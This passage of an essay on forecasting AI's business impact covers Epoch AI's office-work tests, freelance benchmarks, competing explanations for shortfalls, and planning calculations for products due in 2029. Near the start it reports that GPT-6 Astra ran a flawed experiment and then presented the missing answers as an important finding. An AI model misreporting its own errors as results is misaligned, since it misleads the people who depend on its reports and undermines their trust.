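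The failures often involved judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's charts. Both models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis.

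Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easy requirements first. In the next round, in November, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Results on paid freelance work were much worse. The Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures the share of real projects an agent can finish to a professional standard. The best agent finished 2.5% in late 2025, and the best result was still under 5% six months later, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. Stronger models have come out since, so the current figure may be higher.

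Epoch AI used some of the best models available, so a small product budget can't explain the models' failures. But neither these tests nor the surveys isolate the effect of the computing budget. That would require changing the budget while keeping the task, data and staff the same.

### Other explanations, and how to tell them apart

A feature can impress an audience and still fail too often to be useful to a customer. Narayanan and colleagues call this the gap between capability and reliability, and give the example of a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. The executives who slowed their AI projects because of errors were reacting to the same problem.

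Fitting AI into existing work also takes time. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds much smaller effects in labour statistics than in experiments, and suggests that firms first have to reorganise and make other investments. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the technology behind the web was mostly ready by the mid-1990s, but developers needed another decade or two to make full use of it. PwC's survey supports this explanation. ITPro reports that companies with strong "AI foundations", such as systems that let AI work across the whole business, were three times as likely to report meaningful returns. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies may be better both at building these foundations and at getting returns from AI.

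Models often lack information that employees have. More reasoning can't supply an idiom that was missing from a model's training data, or a patient's record stored at another hospital. A new employee gradually learns such things on the job, but models have been poor at this. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played the same complex game repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from experience.

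Finally, forecasters may have reason to promise too much, because an optimistic forecast can help an executive now even if it later proves wrong. Half the chief executives in a survey by BCG (2026) believed that their job depended on getting AI right. In the IBM study from 2025, 64% said that fear of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they understand the benefit. IBM (2026) found that 79% of executives expected AI to contribute significantly to revenue by 2030, but only 24% had a clear idea where it would come from.

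A company could separate several of these causes by experiment. Suppose an online shop's assistant runs on a cheap model and sees only part of each customer's record. The shop sends some requests, chosen at random, to a frontier model, and lets some see the full record. The results, which are invented here, might be:

| Share of requests solved | Partial record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 60% | 85% |
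| Frontier model | 65% | 90% |

Missing data would then account for 25 percentage points and the computing budget for five. If the frontier model had solved 90% with the partial record, the budget would be the main problem. About 1,500 requests in each group would usually be enough to detect a five-point difference, so a large service could run the experiment in a day.

The shop could investigate the last 10% by sending the same request several times. If the assistant sometimes succeeds, it is unreliable, and if it always fails, it lacks some ability or information. If the assistant solves most requests and the shop's costs still don't fall, the problem is probably how the shop organises its work. The shop could measure the effect of incentives by comparing its published forecasts with anonymous ones from the same managers.

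The causes overlap, because a larger model may be more reliable and better at working with incomplete records. The shop would still learn from the experiment whether a bigger computing budget is worth paying for.

### Forecasts that were too low

Firms can also expect too little. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. They asked what share of the main tasks in four occupations a computer could already do. They then showed some of the advisers, chosen at random, estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency:

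- tax clerks: 100%;
- certified tax assistants: 80%;
- tax advisers: 62%;
- auditors: 57%.

This experiment comes closer than any of the surveys to testing whether firms forecast from what AI can do. The advisers' own guesses were significantly lower than the institute's estimates. Those who saw the estimates raised their forecasts for revenue and profit, but didn't change their hiring plans or the number of jobs they advertised. The institute estimates what is technically possible and gives every main task equal weight, so an adviser could underestimate the technology and still be right to keep the clerks.

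The 60% of executives who expect no effect on productivity in the next three years may also be too pessimistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a review that found AI usually raised productivity on particular tasks by 20–60% in controlled studies and by 15–30% in most workplace experiments. If employees use AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week and get 25% more done in that time, total output rises by about 0.9%. The average forecast of 1.4% is therefore reasonable if people keep using AI as little as executives do now. If they used it for ten hours a week with the same gain, output would rise by about 6%.

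Critics of optimistic forecasts have made this mistake too. In December 2024 Narayanan and colleagues found the evidence for scaling up inference unconvincing and doubted that having models write millions of tokens would help with real problems. At the time, reasoning models were poor agents. On a test of reproducing published research, an agent based on OpenAI's o1-mini scored 24%, while one based on a non-reasoning model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 38%. Narayanan and colleagues correctly expected rapid gains once developers trained reasoning models to use tools, but they underestimated the size of those gains. The length of the software tasks that agents can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. Lohn and Musser were also too cautious about the growth of training compute.

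A failed test can also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI reported that the best models struggled to win the strategy game Slay the Spire in the spring of 2026, but were winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty six months later. Even in its tests of office work, Epoch AI had to remove a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. A company that tried AI in April, saw it fail and waited until the following year to try again would have missed such changes.

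Executives and car makers mostly overestimated what finished products would do and how they would affect the business, often within two or three years. The underestimates came from critics and some employers, and were mostly about the models themselves. A forecast can be wrong in both ways if it underestimates what the best model will do in 2029 and overestimates how much of that will reach customers.

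### Planning for 2029

In early 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho showed how to make checkable forecasts. He tried to hand some of his own work to AI and gave a date and a probability for each task. He estimated a 10% chance that AI could move a finished article onto two websites by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. He counts a task as done only if he would use the result.

A company could do the same for three products due at the end of 2029. Each needs its own growth rate:

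| Product | What improves | Rate for planning | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on phones already sold | Size of model needed | 1.7× a year | 5.2× |
| Feature on new phones | Size of model needed, and memory bandwidth | 2.1× a year | 8.8× |
| Free chatbot | Cost of a given performance | 5× a year | 125× |
| High-value agent | Length of task | Doubles every six months | 64× |

**The phone feature.** If better algorithms cut the training compute for a given performance to a third each year, the model needed for that performance shrinks 1.7-fold a year, or 5.2-fold over three years. On an existing phone, a 3-billion-parameter model in 2029 should then match one of about 16 billion today. A new phone could run a larger model, equivalent to one of about 26 billion today if phone memory bandwidth grows 19% a year. The company can test the feature now on open-weight models of those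 two sizes. If the larger one fails, the company shouldn't promise the feature for 2029.

This method is cautious. If small models stay only one or two years behind the frontier on benchmarks, phones will run models that match today's best scores well before the end of 2029. But benchmarks overstate small models' abilities, so the company should not rely on such an early gain.

Suppose the company wants to offer free chatbot users what Fable 5.2 offers now. That model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so an answer that takes 10,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output costs 24 cents. A free service can spend about half a cent per answer, so the cost has to fall 48-fold in three years, or 3.6-fold a year.

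The low end of the published estimates, a 5-fold fall in price each year, is best for planning, because this level of performance will no longer be new. At that rate, the answer would cost about 0.2 cents in 2029. If the price fell only 3-fold a year, it would cost 0.9 cents, which is too much. Frontier training compute also grows 5-fold a year, but this is a coincidence.

A company selling a high-value agent can plan from the progress of the best agents, because its customers will pay more for longer jobs. But growth in spending on compute may slow before 2029, so it is safer to assume that task length will double every six months than every three, as it has recently. Suppose the best agent now succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks, and customers want it to do 40-hour tasks. If they can accept failure half the time, task length has to grow fivefold, which takes 14 months at the six-month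 rate.

They will probably want it to succeed 95% of the time. If the agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work, the task length at which it succeeds half the time has to reach

40 × ln 2 ÷ ln (1 ÷ 0.95) = 540 hours

That is 68 times the present length. Reaching that length would take 18 months if the length doubles every three months, three years if it doubles every six months, and six years if it doubles every twelve months. At the planning rate, the agent would only just be ready by the end of 2029.

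The company can lower this requirement by having a person check the work after every eight hours. The agent then needs 95% reliability over eight hours rather than 40, so the required length falls to 108 hours, which agents would reach in late 2028 at the planning rate. That leaves about a year to connect the agent to customers' systems. Organisations in Deloitte's survey typically waited two to four years for a satisfactory return, so customers who want one by 2030 should start in 2027 with the agents they can already buy.
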